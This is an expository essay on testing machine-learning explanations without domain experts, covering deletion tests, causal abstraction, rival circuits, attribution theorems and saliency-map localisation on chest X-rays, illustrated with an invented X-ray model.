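They also distinguish two ways for an explanation to match a model. The rule "flag every image with the marker" gives the same flag as the invented X-ray model in all four rows of its table, so it is behaviourally faithful about the flags. Explanatory faithfulness is stricter because it requires each step of the explanation to match what the model computes at that stage. The rule fails this test because it has no step for the opacity term that the model also computes.

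The four conditions would be too strict as a definition of every good explanation. The loan counterfactual, that the bank would have lent to the applicant if her income had been £45,000, is true and useful to her, but it isn't causal-mechanistic because it describes no internal steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the conditions to define one field of research, and they think other kinds of explanation may be valuable too. A general definition could still require explanations to be falsifiable and about causes in the model, but require a mechanism only when an explanation claims to describe one.

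Their approach also requires little knowledge of the model's subject. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a researcher interpreting a model of proteins needs a good theory of how neural networks represent things but only minimal knowledge of proteins, and may learn something new about proteins from the model. If they are right, evidence unknown to the field is less of an obstacle for this approach than for a panel of experts, who would have to recognise it.

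### A deletion test

The simplest test is to delete the cue that an explanation names, change nothing else, and run the model again. For the flagged X-ray with both cues, nine out of ten radiologists preferred explanation A (the opacity) to explanation B (the marker). When the question is why the model flagged this image rather than leaving it unflagged, an explanation passes if deleting its cue removes the flag.

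| Version of the image | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.9 | Yes |
| Without the opacity | 0.7 | Yes |
| Without the marker | 0.2 | No |

Explanation B passes the deletion test and explanation A fails, although the radiologists voted for A. Swapping the model's two weights reverses these results, so the test results change with the model, unlike the radiologists' vote.

A supporter of explanation A could reply that it only ever meant that the opacity raised the score, and the opacity did raise it. The definition therefore has to settle what the explanation claims before anyone runs the test. Otherwise, people can rescue a failed explanation by changing what it means.

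Deleting one cue at a time can also mislead. Suppose a third model gives both cues a weight of 0.5, so that the image scores 1.0. If only one cue is deleted, the image still scores 0.5, which is just enough for a flag. Both explanations therefore fail, although deleting both cues would lower the score to 0. The correct explanation is that either cue was enough, and finding it requires deleting the cues together as well as separately. With thirty cues there are over a billion combinations, so researchers can try only some of them.

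Removing a cue from a real image raises a further problem, because something has to fill the space. A black rectangle may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model may respond to the rectangle rather than to the missing cue. Muhumuza and Kalenzi tried to avoid this by painting over corner text with realistic tissue. Someone also has to know which pixels make up the opacity, and that person may well be a radiologist. This involves a domain expert again, but only to outline a patch of lung. She doesn't judge whether the explanation is convincing, and her outline doesn't determine what the model does when the patch is removed.

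Besides deleting parts of the input, researchers can delete parts of the model, which they call ablation. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) list ablation among the experiments that can support a claim about what a part does, along with varying the part's settings and replacing it with a simpler equivalent. They point out that such experiments show only that the claim is consistent with the cases tested, and that an unusual input might still contradict it. If a part is small enough, a mathematical derivation is better evidence because it covers every input. The invented X-ray model has only four possible inputs, so trying them all amounts to a proof.

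### Testing a mechanism by swapping internal states

A deletion test can show that the marker mattered without showing how the model used it. To test a claim about the mechanism, researchers often use a framework called causal abstraction. They write down a simple algorithm, match each of its intermediate steps to some part of the network, and check whether changing a step has the same effect as changing the matching part.

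Suppose a neural network has learned to behave like the X-ray formula, and a researcher claims that a certain group of neurons records whether the marker is present. She could test this as follows:

1. She runs the network on an image with the marker and no opacity, and saves the state of those neurons.
2. She runs it on an image with an opacity and no marker, which it wouldn't normally flag. Partway through, she overwrites the neurons with the state she saved.
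3. She works out what the algorithm predicts. The opacity contributes 0.2 and the marker now contributes 0.7, so the score should be 0.9 and the network should flag the image.
4. She compares the prediction with what the network does.

If the neurons actually record the opacity, overwriting them will remove it. The score will then be 0 and the network won't flag the image, which contradicts her claim. She repeats the test with many pairs of images, and the share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. A value of 1 means the network always did what the algorithm predicted.

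A network may spread one piece of information over many neurons and use each neuron for several purposes. Researchers therefore convert the network's internal state into new coordinates, swap some of them, and convert the result back. The conversion function is called an alignment map. The simplest map leaves the neurons as they are. A linear map can only mix them in fixed proportions, much like rotating a set of axes, while a non-linear map can itself be a neural network. Researchers usually train the map to maximize the accuracy, which is open to a serious objection.

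### Can any network match any algorithm?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers put no limits on the map, they can match any network to any algorithm for the same task. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Every layer of the network preserves all the information about the input.
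- At every layer, there is some internal state that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, the proof works because an unlimited map can recover the network's exact input from its internal state. The map can then select whatever internal state makes the remaining layers produce the algorithm's answer. The score is perfect, but the researcher is crediting the network with computation done by the map.

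Sutter and colleagues also trained maps, since a proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, and sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks which of the two people is giving and answers with the other. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But with a non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size before the models had any training, when their weights were random.

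A model with random weights has learned nothing about names or giving, so its perfect score came from the map. Some saliency maps failed a similar check when they hardly changed after researchers randomised a network's weights. A definition that accepted any explanation with a high enough interchange accuracy would be as insensitive to the model as the radiologists' vote.

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, these came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would hope from a test that measures something about the model. However, there is good evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear maps in this experiment but admit they can't formally justify this. Even the linear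 maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

A better reply is to test the map on cases unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The map seems to have learned about particular names rather than a general mechanism. A definition could therefore require, without relying on domain experts, that a map work on new kinds of input and fail on a network with random weights.

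These checks don't specify how complicated a map may be or how different the new inputs should be. Researchers had a similar argument about probes, small programs trained to read information out of a network, and never settled it. The deletion test avoids this problem because it has no map. It changes the image and measures the output, so it provides less information about mechanisms but is much less prone to this kind of error.

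### When several explanations pass

Even a simple map that works on new inputs may have rivals that do just as well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network could get the same results through different steps. It could check that at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are, or it could check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is, and accept either case.

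The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit in it, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output and can run by itself. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then started with two algorithms instead and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

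The median number of rival explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had only one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once lowered the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different. But they think anyone who believes the problem disappears at scale should show why, and they have some evidence that it doesn't disappear quickly. They trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

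When several explanations predict a model's outputs equally well, how much their differences matter depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict the outputs can use any of them. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. The difference could matter, though, to an engineer who wants to repair a model. If two circuits can each produce the same output and she removes one, the model may still produce that output using the other.

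Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter tests for people who want a single explanation. For example, researchers could have to account for every internal state of the network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. They could also combine several kinds of evidence, perhaps including benchmarks where they already know the right components. Choosing the smallest explanation isn't enough. In these experiments, doing so didn't narrow the candidates to one, and a difference of one neuron would be a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

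Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful. They argue that each successful network has its own unique explanation, consisting of the computations it actually performs. If a researcher's explanation predicts the internal states at every layer and still holds under interventions, they think it is probably close to the true one, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. Philosophers use the same argument to defend belief in electrons.

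The argument is reasonable when false explanations rarely succeed. In the XOR network, though, tens of thousands of mostly incompatible explanations succeed, and at most a few of them can be right. Some would probably fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test, which demands more than reading each neuron as a 0 or a 1. Even so, success this common is hard to call a miracle. Even if a network has only one true mechanism, researchers may not be able to tell which one it is.

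An expert-free definition is compatible with this result if meeting it means only that an explanation has passed certain tests, not that no other explanation would pass them. "The opacity" still fails the deletion test for the original X-ray model, however many rival explanations there are. Rejecting false explanations is useful even if more than one candidate remains, as long as researchers don't present the first one they find as *the* mechanism.

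### When attribution scores are no better than guessing

Another way to avoid experts is to choose an attribution method with good mathematical properties, but these don't guarantee that its attributions are reliable. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for reasonably flexible types of model, including neural networks, methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the model behaves. These methods include the popular SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a reference input (or an average over several). It is linear if the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each.

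An invented loan model shows how completeness can hide what a customer needs to know. Suppose the only input is income, and the reference applicant earns £20,000. Two banks use different models:

| Income | Score at bank 1 | Score at bank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (reference) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| £30,000 (applicant) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| £31,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

A complete method must attribute 0.3 to the applicant's income at both banks, because 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and income is the only input. But earning £1,000 more would help her at bank 1 and hurt her at bank 2. She can't tell from the attribution which bank she is dealing with, although she could by running each model once more with an income of £31,000.

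Bilodeau and colleagues consider several uses of explanations, including advising people on how to get a different decision, describing how a model behaves around a particular input, and finding out whether it relies on a spurious feature. They prove that complete and linear methods can fail at these tasks, but the methods may still work on particular models. In the invented X-ray model, for example, the attributions of 0.2 and 0.7 are exactly right because the model just adds two terms.

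Bilodeau and colleagues reply to this objection in the same paper. They recommend defining the task first, and show that simply running the model repeatedly can then work better than many complex attribution methods. The deletion test is a small example of this approach. The theorems are therefore a problem for defining explanations as attribution scores, but they support defining them as answers to precise questions, found by experiment.

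Merry and colleagues reach a similar view by different reasoning. They count an attribution as evidence at most, because it isn't yet a claim about what the model does. "The marker has a score of 0.7" becomes an explanation only when someone adds a statement that could be wrong, such as "the model would not have flagged this image without the marker".

### Do people return through the choice of language?

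An experiment can show that an explanation is true, but the explanation still has to be in a language that someone can read. Critics could argue that expert-free definitions therefore still depend on human judgement.

Merry and colleagues set out to define explainability with a criterion that regulators can test, instead of relying on the intuition that we know an explainable model when we see one. They divide a model into parts and require a hypothesis about what each part does, and evidence for it. They also require an explanation of how the parts combine, since knowing the effects of age and of blood pressure on a risk score doesn't reveal whether the model adds or multiplies them. If the explanations cover every part and every combination, the model counts as inherently explainable. A model that doesn't meet the criterion may still be explainable in some other way.

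The invented X-ray model easily meets this definition. Each term of its formula is a part, the sum and the threshold explain how the parts combine, and the table of four inputs is the evidence. No radiologist has to approve these. Merry and colleagues state that an explanation can be complete and valid even when the model is wrong about the world.

But the underlying definitions still involve people. Merry and colleagues tie an explanation to an audience, a purpose and a language, as in the case of the New Zealand risk charts. The audience has to be able to understand the language, which seems harmless. The hypothesis and the evidence can be in different languages, so a doctor can read that a part of a model "creates a U-shaped risk curve" over age while a statistician checks the algebra.

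Their definition of a verifiable claim is more troublesome. It requires a method for determining whether the claim describes the model accurately, and the intended audience must accept that method as adequate. On a strict reading, the method must both work and be accepted. On a looser reading, acceptance is enough, so radiologists who regard a show of hands as adequate evidence could verify explanation A by voting for it. Merry and colleagues compare their rule to peer review, in which different communities apply different standards, and this comparison does little to rule out the looser reading.

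A definition could require the method to give correct results on models whose workings are already known, regardless of what the audience thinks. A vote would fail this requirement because it gives the same result for both versions of the X-ray model. The audience could still choose the explanation's wording and purpose without deciding what is true.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give the reader a role, although they insist that explanations be about what is in the model. They say the best explanation depends on which concepts the reader already has and what she wants to do. Someone making a crude change to a model needs less precision than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour. The reader's concepts and goals affect the choice between accurate explanations, but they give no reason to prefer an inaccurate one.

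Ayonrinde and Jaburi's larger assumption, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism, is that people can understand the mechanisms at all. In its strong form, people could understand everything important about how such a network behaves, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, they could understand most of it. But a network may rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which no human could ever grasp. They say mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless such concepts are rare, but they offer no argument that they are. Schwartz, who expects machines to use ideas beyond human understanding, would presumably doubt the principle.

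This is a dependence on people, but not on domain experts or their opinions. Researchers can use the prediction task from human-grounded evaluation to measure whether readers understand an explanation. For instance, a reader who has understood "the marker" should be able to predict the model's output when someone crops the marker out of the image. Lay people can take this test, and researchers can check their answers against the model's output. If nobody can pass it, the explanation may be true, but it hasn't helped anyone understand the model.

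### Three further criteria

An explanation can be true of the model without being good. Every network has what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a straightforward explanation, a complete record of its calculations for a given input. This record formally proves that the network gives that output, so it would pass any test of accuracy. But for a large network, it is also an enormous list of multiplications, from which a doctor would learn nothing about why the model flagged her patient.

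Three more criteria could help to separate useful explanations from records like this one. They seem to come from separate literatures rather than from a single proposal, so there is no guarantee that an explanation that meets one will meet the others:

- Localisation requires an explanation to say where the evidence lies, in the input or inside the model. For the X-ray, this might be the corner of the image or the neurons that respond to it.
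- Physical attribution requires it to name a measurable property, component or process in the world that the model responds to, such as the marker that the hospital puts on its X-rays.
- Actionability requires it to enable someone to do something that they couldn't do as well without it, such as removing the markers and retraining the model.

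## Localisation: saying where the evidence lies

An explanation may point to a place in the input or inside the model. In the invented X-ray example, the place in the input is the corner with the hospital's marker, and the place in the model is the term 0.7 × hospital marker.

Finding the evidence in the input doesn't reveal where the model processes it, or vice versa. Someone who deletes the corner and sees the flag disappear has located the evidence in the input without examining the model's internals. Muhumuza and Kalenzi did examine the internals and found an attention head that responded to text in the corner, but switching off that head hardly affected the diagnoses.

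### Scoring a heat map against a box

Researchers usually test a claim about a place in an image by measuring its overlap with an area that someone has marked by hand. Suppose they divide an X-ray into small squares. A heat map highlights 20 of them, the hand-drawn reference box covers 25, and the two areas share 15. The most common score, intersection over union (IoU), divides the shared squares by all the squares in either area:

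IoU = 15 / (20 + 25 − 15) = 0.5

Subtracting 15 avoids counting the shared squares twice. A score of 1 means the areas match exactly, and 0 means they don't overlap.

A more lenient score uses only the hottest point on the map and counts a hit if that point lies inside the reference area. The two scores can disagree. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) show a map of fluid around a lung that has an IoU of only 0.078, but its hottest point is a hit. In another of their X-rays, the outlines overlap well, with an IoU of 0.682, but the chosen point is a miss.

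A computer can calculate both scores, but a radiologist has to draw the box. She draws it where she sees disease, so the scores measure how well the map agrees with her. An accurate map of the original X-ray model would mostly highlight the marker, and if it highlighted only the marker, it would score 0 against a box around the lung. A false map that highlighted the lung would score well. Weina Jin and colleagues therefore count such scores as a computed form of plausibility. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) similarly object that this kind of scoring assumes the classifier relies on the features people use, which research on shortcuts has shown to be a wrong assumption.

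A map can even score fairly well without any connection to the model. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compares saliency maps for collapsed lungs with reference outlines. It also tests a dummy map, the average of the outlines from all the training and validation images, which is the same for every patient. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the dummy scored 0.142, as well as or better than most of the saliency methods, whose scores ranged from 0.024 to 0.224. The dummy presumably did this well because collapsed lungs show up in similar places in most patients.

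### Saliency maps and radiologists' markings

Even radiologists don't draw identical outlines, so a fair comparison has to allow for their differences. Saporta and colleagues asked two radiologists to draw reference outlines of ten findings on chest X-rays from Stanford. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings, and their agreement with the reference became the human benchmark for testing seven saliency methods.

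The best combination was Grad-CAM with the DenseNet-121 network. In the July 2022 version of the preprint, its IoU was on average 26.6% worse than the human benchmark, and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. The results varied a lot between findings. For lung lesions, the IoU was 76.2% worse, but for consolidation, where fluid or other material replaces the air in part of the lung, it was 56.1% better. Grad-CAM did worst relative to the human benchmark on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places at once.

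The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is hard to interpret. The classifier was excellent at detecting them, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point on the map was on the device only 35.7% of the time. The maps may have been wrong, or they may have correctly shown that the classifier relied on other signs of severe illness, since very ill patients often have tubes. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the method or the model causes the poor localisation. Painting over the devices and running the classifier again would help show which.

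Researchers still use these outlines. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) used them to test language models that can read images, and *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used them to test Grad-CAM on two newly trained classifiers. The map's hottest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with a hit rate of 88.8% for radiologists.

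They also asked whether a sensible-looking location means that the model is right. For each finding that a classifier flagged, they divided the share of the map's heat that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covered. If the chest covers 60% of the image and gets 90% of the heat, the result is 1.5. They then calculated how often a correct flag would get a higher value than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing, and did the same for the model's own confidence. These are the results for DenseNet-121:

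| Source of X-rays | Heat on the chest | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital that supplied the training data | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Two hospitals in Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The maps were informative only in Hanoi, and even there less so than confidence. Combining the maps with confidence didn't help much. Chapagai and colleagues calibrated a combined warning system at the original hospital, where flags with more heat on the chest were slightly more often wrong at a given level of confidence. In Hanoi, flags with more heat on the chest were more often right, so adding the maps made the warnings worse.

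Unfaithful maps are only part of the problem. These maps depended on what the classifiers had learned, since they changed when the researchers randomised the classifiers' upper layers. But a confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so even an accurate map of the false alarm will highlight the chest. A more precise measure than "on the chest" might work better. The study didn't test how radiologists would use the maps.

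Some developers report much better overlap for their own models. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean IoU of 0.72 and a hit rate of 91% on 912 CT images, and *HybridCATNet* reports an IoU of 0.812 for pneumonia on X-rays. The images, diseases and models differ from those in the Stanford comparison, so these results don't show that saliency maps in general have improved. If the maps are faithful, the overlap is an encouraging sign that these two models use the right part of the image, but the dummy map shows that overlap can't establish faithfulness.

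### Planting a cue

Researchers can avoid relying on a radiologist's box by putting the evidence into the images themselves. A simple version for X-rays would go like this:

1. Stamp a small square in the bottom corner of every pneumonia image in the training set, and leave the other images alone.
2. Train a model on these images. It will probably learn to rely on the stamp, which predicts pneumonia perfectly.
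3. Add the stamp to images of healthy patients. If the model now flags them, it does rely on the stamp.
4. Make a heat map for each flagged image and measure its overlap with the stamp.

The program that added the stamp recorded its location, so nobody has to draw a box around it. If the stamp covers four squares and the map highlights five, including all four, the IoU is 4 / (4 + 5 − 4) = 0.8. A map that highlights the lung instead scores 0, even though it might have impressed a radiologist. The third step is essential because a model could ignore the stamp and use the lung.

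The test also needs a second model that doesn't rely on the stamp. A method that highlights any small bright square would score well on the first model, but it would also highlight the stamp for the second, which would be a false alarm.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in this way and confirmed that their models relied on them. They tested feature attribution, concept activation (which measures how a model responds to a concept the user specifies) and training-point ranking (which lists the training examples that mattered most for an output). The explanations were ineffective for users who don't know beforehand which cue to look for, as is usually the case with a real shortcut. They were especially ineffective when the cue was hard to see, like a blurred background. Feature attribution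 also sometimes pointed to a planted cue when the model didn't rely on it.

Such false alarms can make a method nearly useless even if it rarely misses a real shortcut. Suppose 10 models out of 100 rely on a hospital's marker, and a method points to the marker for nine of those 10 but also for 54 of the other 90. Only nine of the 63 models it flags, or one in seven, actually rely on the marker.

A follow-up, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), also deals with unknown cues. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on the same scale and concludes that some may be effective after all. Both papers could be right, because explanations of a model that relies on a cue might differ systematically from explanations of one that doesn't. A program that compares many of each could detect the difference, while a user with a single map has nothing to compare it with.

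Planted cues let researchers check without an expert whether an explanation points to the right place, but a method that finds a planted stamp may still miss a subtler shortcut in real data. Some cues, such as a blur over the whole background, hardly have a location. The same may be true of the signal that let networks predict patients' race from X-rays, which remained even when researchers filtered out all but the finest detail. An accurate explanation of such a model would have to describe the cue without pointing to a spot.

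### Finding the parts that do the work

Claims about places inside a model need a different test, because nobody can identify the right neurons by looking at them. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding these places. One part of it covers circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task. In a typical task, a language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary".

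To test a proposed circuit, the benchmark leaves the circuit alone and replaces everything outside it with the values that the model would compute for a different sentence, usually one with a different right answer. If the circuit does the work, the model should still say "Mary". The score is

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

where *m* is how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to the other sentence's answer. Suppose the whole model prefers "Mary" by 4 points. When the benchmark replaces everything, the model prefers the other answer by 4 points, so *m*(nothing) is −4. If the model prefers "Mary" by 2 points with only the circuit intact, then *f* = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. A score of 1 means that the preference is as strong as in the whole model.

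A circuit that included the whole model would automatically get a 1, so the benchmark calculates *f* for a range of circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards. It combines the results into two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of *f* over all sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between *f* and 1, and 0 is best. The two scores can disagree, because a circuit may do better than the whole model by leaving out parts that hurt performance. If *f* were 1.5 at every size, the CPR would be a good 1.5, but the CMD would be a poor 0.5. CMD is more useful for explaining what the model does, since the parts that hurt performance are also part of the mechanism.

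A circuit can be tested without asking a domain expert whether it looks convincing, but someone has to choose the comparison sentence, and that choice partly determines what counts as the right circuit. If the comparison sentence only replaces one of the original names with a random one, the circuit only has to make the right name more likely than the random one, which is a different task from choosing between Mary and John.

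Mueller and colleagues found that the best method on average uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. On the sentences about names, its CMD for GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied language model, was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On difficult school science questions with the larger Llama 3.1, it was 0.22, compared with 0.74.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a circuit that they had specified in advance, which is similar to planting a cue in an image. Their results show that a method can do very well on one model and badly on another where the right answer is known. A slower method, which tests each connection directly, had the best CMD on GPT-2 Small, at 0.02. But it scored only 0.28 at picking out the connections in the known circuit, where guessing gives about 0.5 and the best method got 0.81. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they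 may have used too few examples, because the method takes so long to run. Another possible reason is that it tests connections one at a time, which can give the wrong answer when several of them matter together, as deleting one cue at a time did for the X-ray model with equal weights.

The other part of the benchmark is about variables, the intermediate values in a proposed algorithm. It uses the swapping test described earlier. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a 1, while adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If a researcher has found where a model stores the carried digit, she should be able to copy that part of its internal state from the second sum into the first and make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

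The most successful method learned a linear map, using the proposed algorithm as a guide. Sparse autoencoders, a popular way to split a model's internal state into many separate features, did no better than using the raw neurons. No method convincingly found the carried digit. Results were no better than chance for one model, and the best result for Llama 3.1 was 65%. The models may not carry digits at all, or they may store them in a non-linear form that these methods miss.

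*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which several teams tried to improve on these results. One team averaged the scores from several circuit-finding methods and raised the best CPR for GPT-2 Small on the name task from 2.30 to 2.43. Another removed connections whose effect was positive in some samples and negative in others. This often gave an excellent CMD, but for Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice questions the CMD was 0.45, much worse than the 0.09 of an existing method.

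For variables, the improvement came from methods that included non-linear maps. This may be because the models store some information non-linearly. But Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores from non-linear maps on networks with random weights, so I would want to see the new methods fail on such networks before concluding they had found anything. The benchmark's hidden test data offers some protection, since for the name task it contains names that aren't in the public data.

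### Where a fact is and where to change it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that the place where researchers had located a fact in a language model was often not the best place to change it. The location didn't predict where editing would work best, though it seems reasonable to expect that it would.

This also weakens a common way of confirming a location, which is to edit the model there and check that its behaviour changes as expected. Hase and colleagues call this step reasonable but incomplete. A successful edit doesn't show that the edit had to be made there, that editing elsewhere would have worked less well, or that edits work better where the evidence of location is stronger.

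The invented X-ray model shows how this can happen. Suppose an engineer wants it to stop flagging patients who have the marker but no opacity, while still flagging those who have both. She could reduce the marker's weight from 0.7 to 0.4:

| Opacity | Hospital marker | Score with a marker weight of 0.4 | Flagged at 0.5? | Original score | Flagged at 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | No | 0.0 | No |
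| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | No | 0.2 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | No | 0.7 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.9 | Yes |

The last two columns show that she would get the same flags by leaving the weight alone and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. The marker enters the calculation through its weight, and the threshold isn't specific to the marker. If she had changed only the threshold, she could have wrongly concluded from the edit's success that she had found where the model stores the marker.

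The statement that the marker enters through its weight is still true and would pass a swapping test. But an accurate location doesn't settle which repair is best, so someone who wants to repair a model has to compare possible repairs.

### Different evidence in the same place

An accurate location may also not show what the model has found there. For example, one classifier for collapsed lungs might respond to the edge of the collapsed lung, while another relies on the chest drain, the shortcut described earlier. If the drain runs past the edge of the lung, accurate heat maps of the two classifiers could highlight the same patch of the X-ray.

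Colin and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters to people who use heat maps. They recruited 1,150 people online and showed them images with a classifier's answers. Some participants also saw heat maps. All participants then predicted the classifier's answers for new images without maps. In one task, a classifier meant to distinguish huskies from wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass. After three rounds of training, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. They only needed to notice that the maps highlighted the background rather than the animal, which requires no expertise.

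In another task, half of the images were ones that a high-performing classifier had got wrong. Grad-CAM didn't help here, as people who had seen its maps scored 54.1% and those who hadn't scored 58.8%. None of the six methods tested gave a significant benefit on this task. The methods' faithfulness scores didn't predict when they would help people. Measures of how complex a map was, or how hard it was to tell *what* in the image had driven the decision, were better predictors of failure.

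Localisation is still useful in an expert-free definition because it makes an explanation easier to test. If the explanation is "The model relied on the bottom-left corner", an experimenter knows exactly what to delete. But the definition can't require localisation of every good explanation, since some cues, like blur, have no particular location. Localisation alone also isn't enough to tell the two lung classifiers apart. Deleting the highlighted patch would remove both the drain and the edge of the lung, so both classifiers might stop flagging the image. The experimenter would have to paint out only the drain, which requires knowing what the patch contains as well as where it is.

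## Physical attribution: naming what in the world the model responds to

A heat map of either lung classifier doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the chest drain or to the edge of the lung. Physical attribution requires an explanation to name the measurable property, component or process in the world that the model responds to. Unlike "the corner of the image", "the hospital's marker" meets this criterion, provided the model does respond to the marker.

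The term "physical attribution" has no settled meaning. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, use it for reference values that they calculate from the equations of a physical system, without looking at the model. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey, uses the category "physical representations" for methods that build a physical model into a machine-learning model. The survey warns that these methods may not work everywhere, because many real problems have no precise mathematical definition. Neither paper uses its term for a requirement that an explanation could pass or fail.

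### A number, a name and a cause

Ordinary feature attribution gives each input a number without identifying what the input measures. This matters little for a column headed "income in pounds" but a great deal for pixels and raw signals. *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) describes a network that looks for damage in 1.5-second recordings of air pressure from 37 sensors. For one recording, the attribution picks out three sensors and a few short bursts in their signals. The bursts probably come from some cyclic process in the air, but the paper calls them physically difficult to interpret. The researchers know the location, timing and units of the evidence, but can't identify the process that produced it.

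A physical attribution is also not a claim about causes in the world. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish the attribution of a prediction from a causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. They argue that most attribution methods calculate associations relative to chosen reference data. The results become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers rarely state those assumptions.

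These choices can even lead a method to credit something that the model ignores. Suppose an X-ray model computes 0.7 × hospital marker and doesn't use the opacity at all. In the data, half the images have both the marker and an opacity, and the other half have neither. An image with both scores 0.7, which is 0.35 above the average. Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, divide this 0.35 by revealing the features one at a time, in every order, and averaging what each one adds. The program therefore needs a rule for features it hasn't revealed yet:

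| Rule for a hidden feature | Credit to opacity | Credit to marker |
|---|---|---|
| Fill it in at random from the data | 0 | 0.35 |
| Fill in what usually accompanies the revealed feature | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Under the second rule, revealing the opacity implies the marker, so the opacity gets half the credit. This split describes the data fairly but misrepresents the model. Physical attribution needs the first rule or, better, an experiment on the model. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

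Even a perfect experiment on a model doesn't establish what causes what in the world. Deleting a chest drain from an image may show that a classifier responds to drains, but drains don't cause lungs to collapse. People also can't always repeat the experiment outside the computer. *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling* (2020) points out that temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide in a building depend on one another. Changing only one of them is much harder in a real room than in a model's input. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for systems of this kind, says that its attributions, unlike a full causal model, don't explain the system's complete dynamics.

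### Faults in a ventilation system

Many office buildings control the air in each room with a device that lets in fresh air through a damper and warms it with hot water. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (Sipple and Youssef, 2022) trained a neural network to spot faulty devices from measurements such as room temperature, airflow and the position of the hot-water valve. To explain an alarm, it found the most similar normal readings in the training data and used Integrated Gradients to calculate how much each measurement contributed to the difference.

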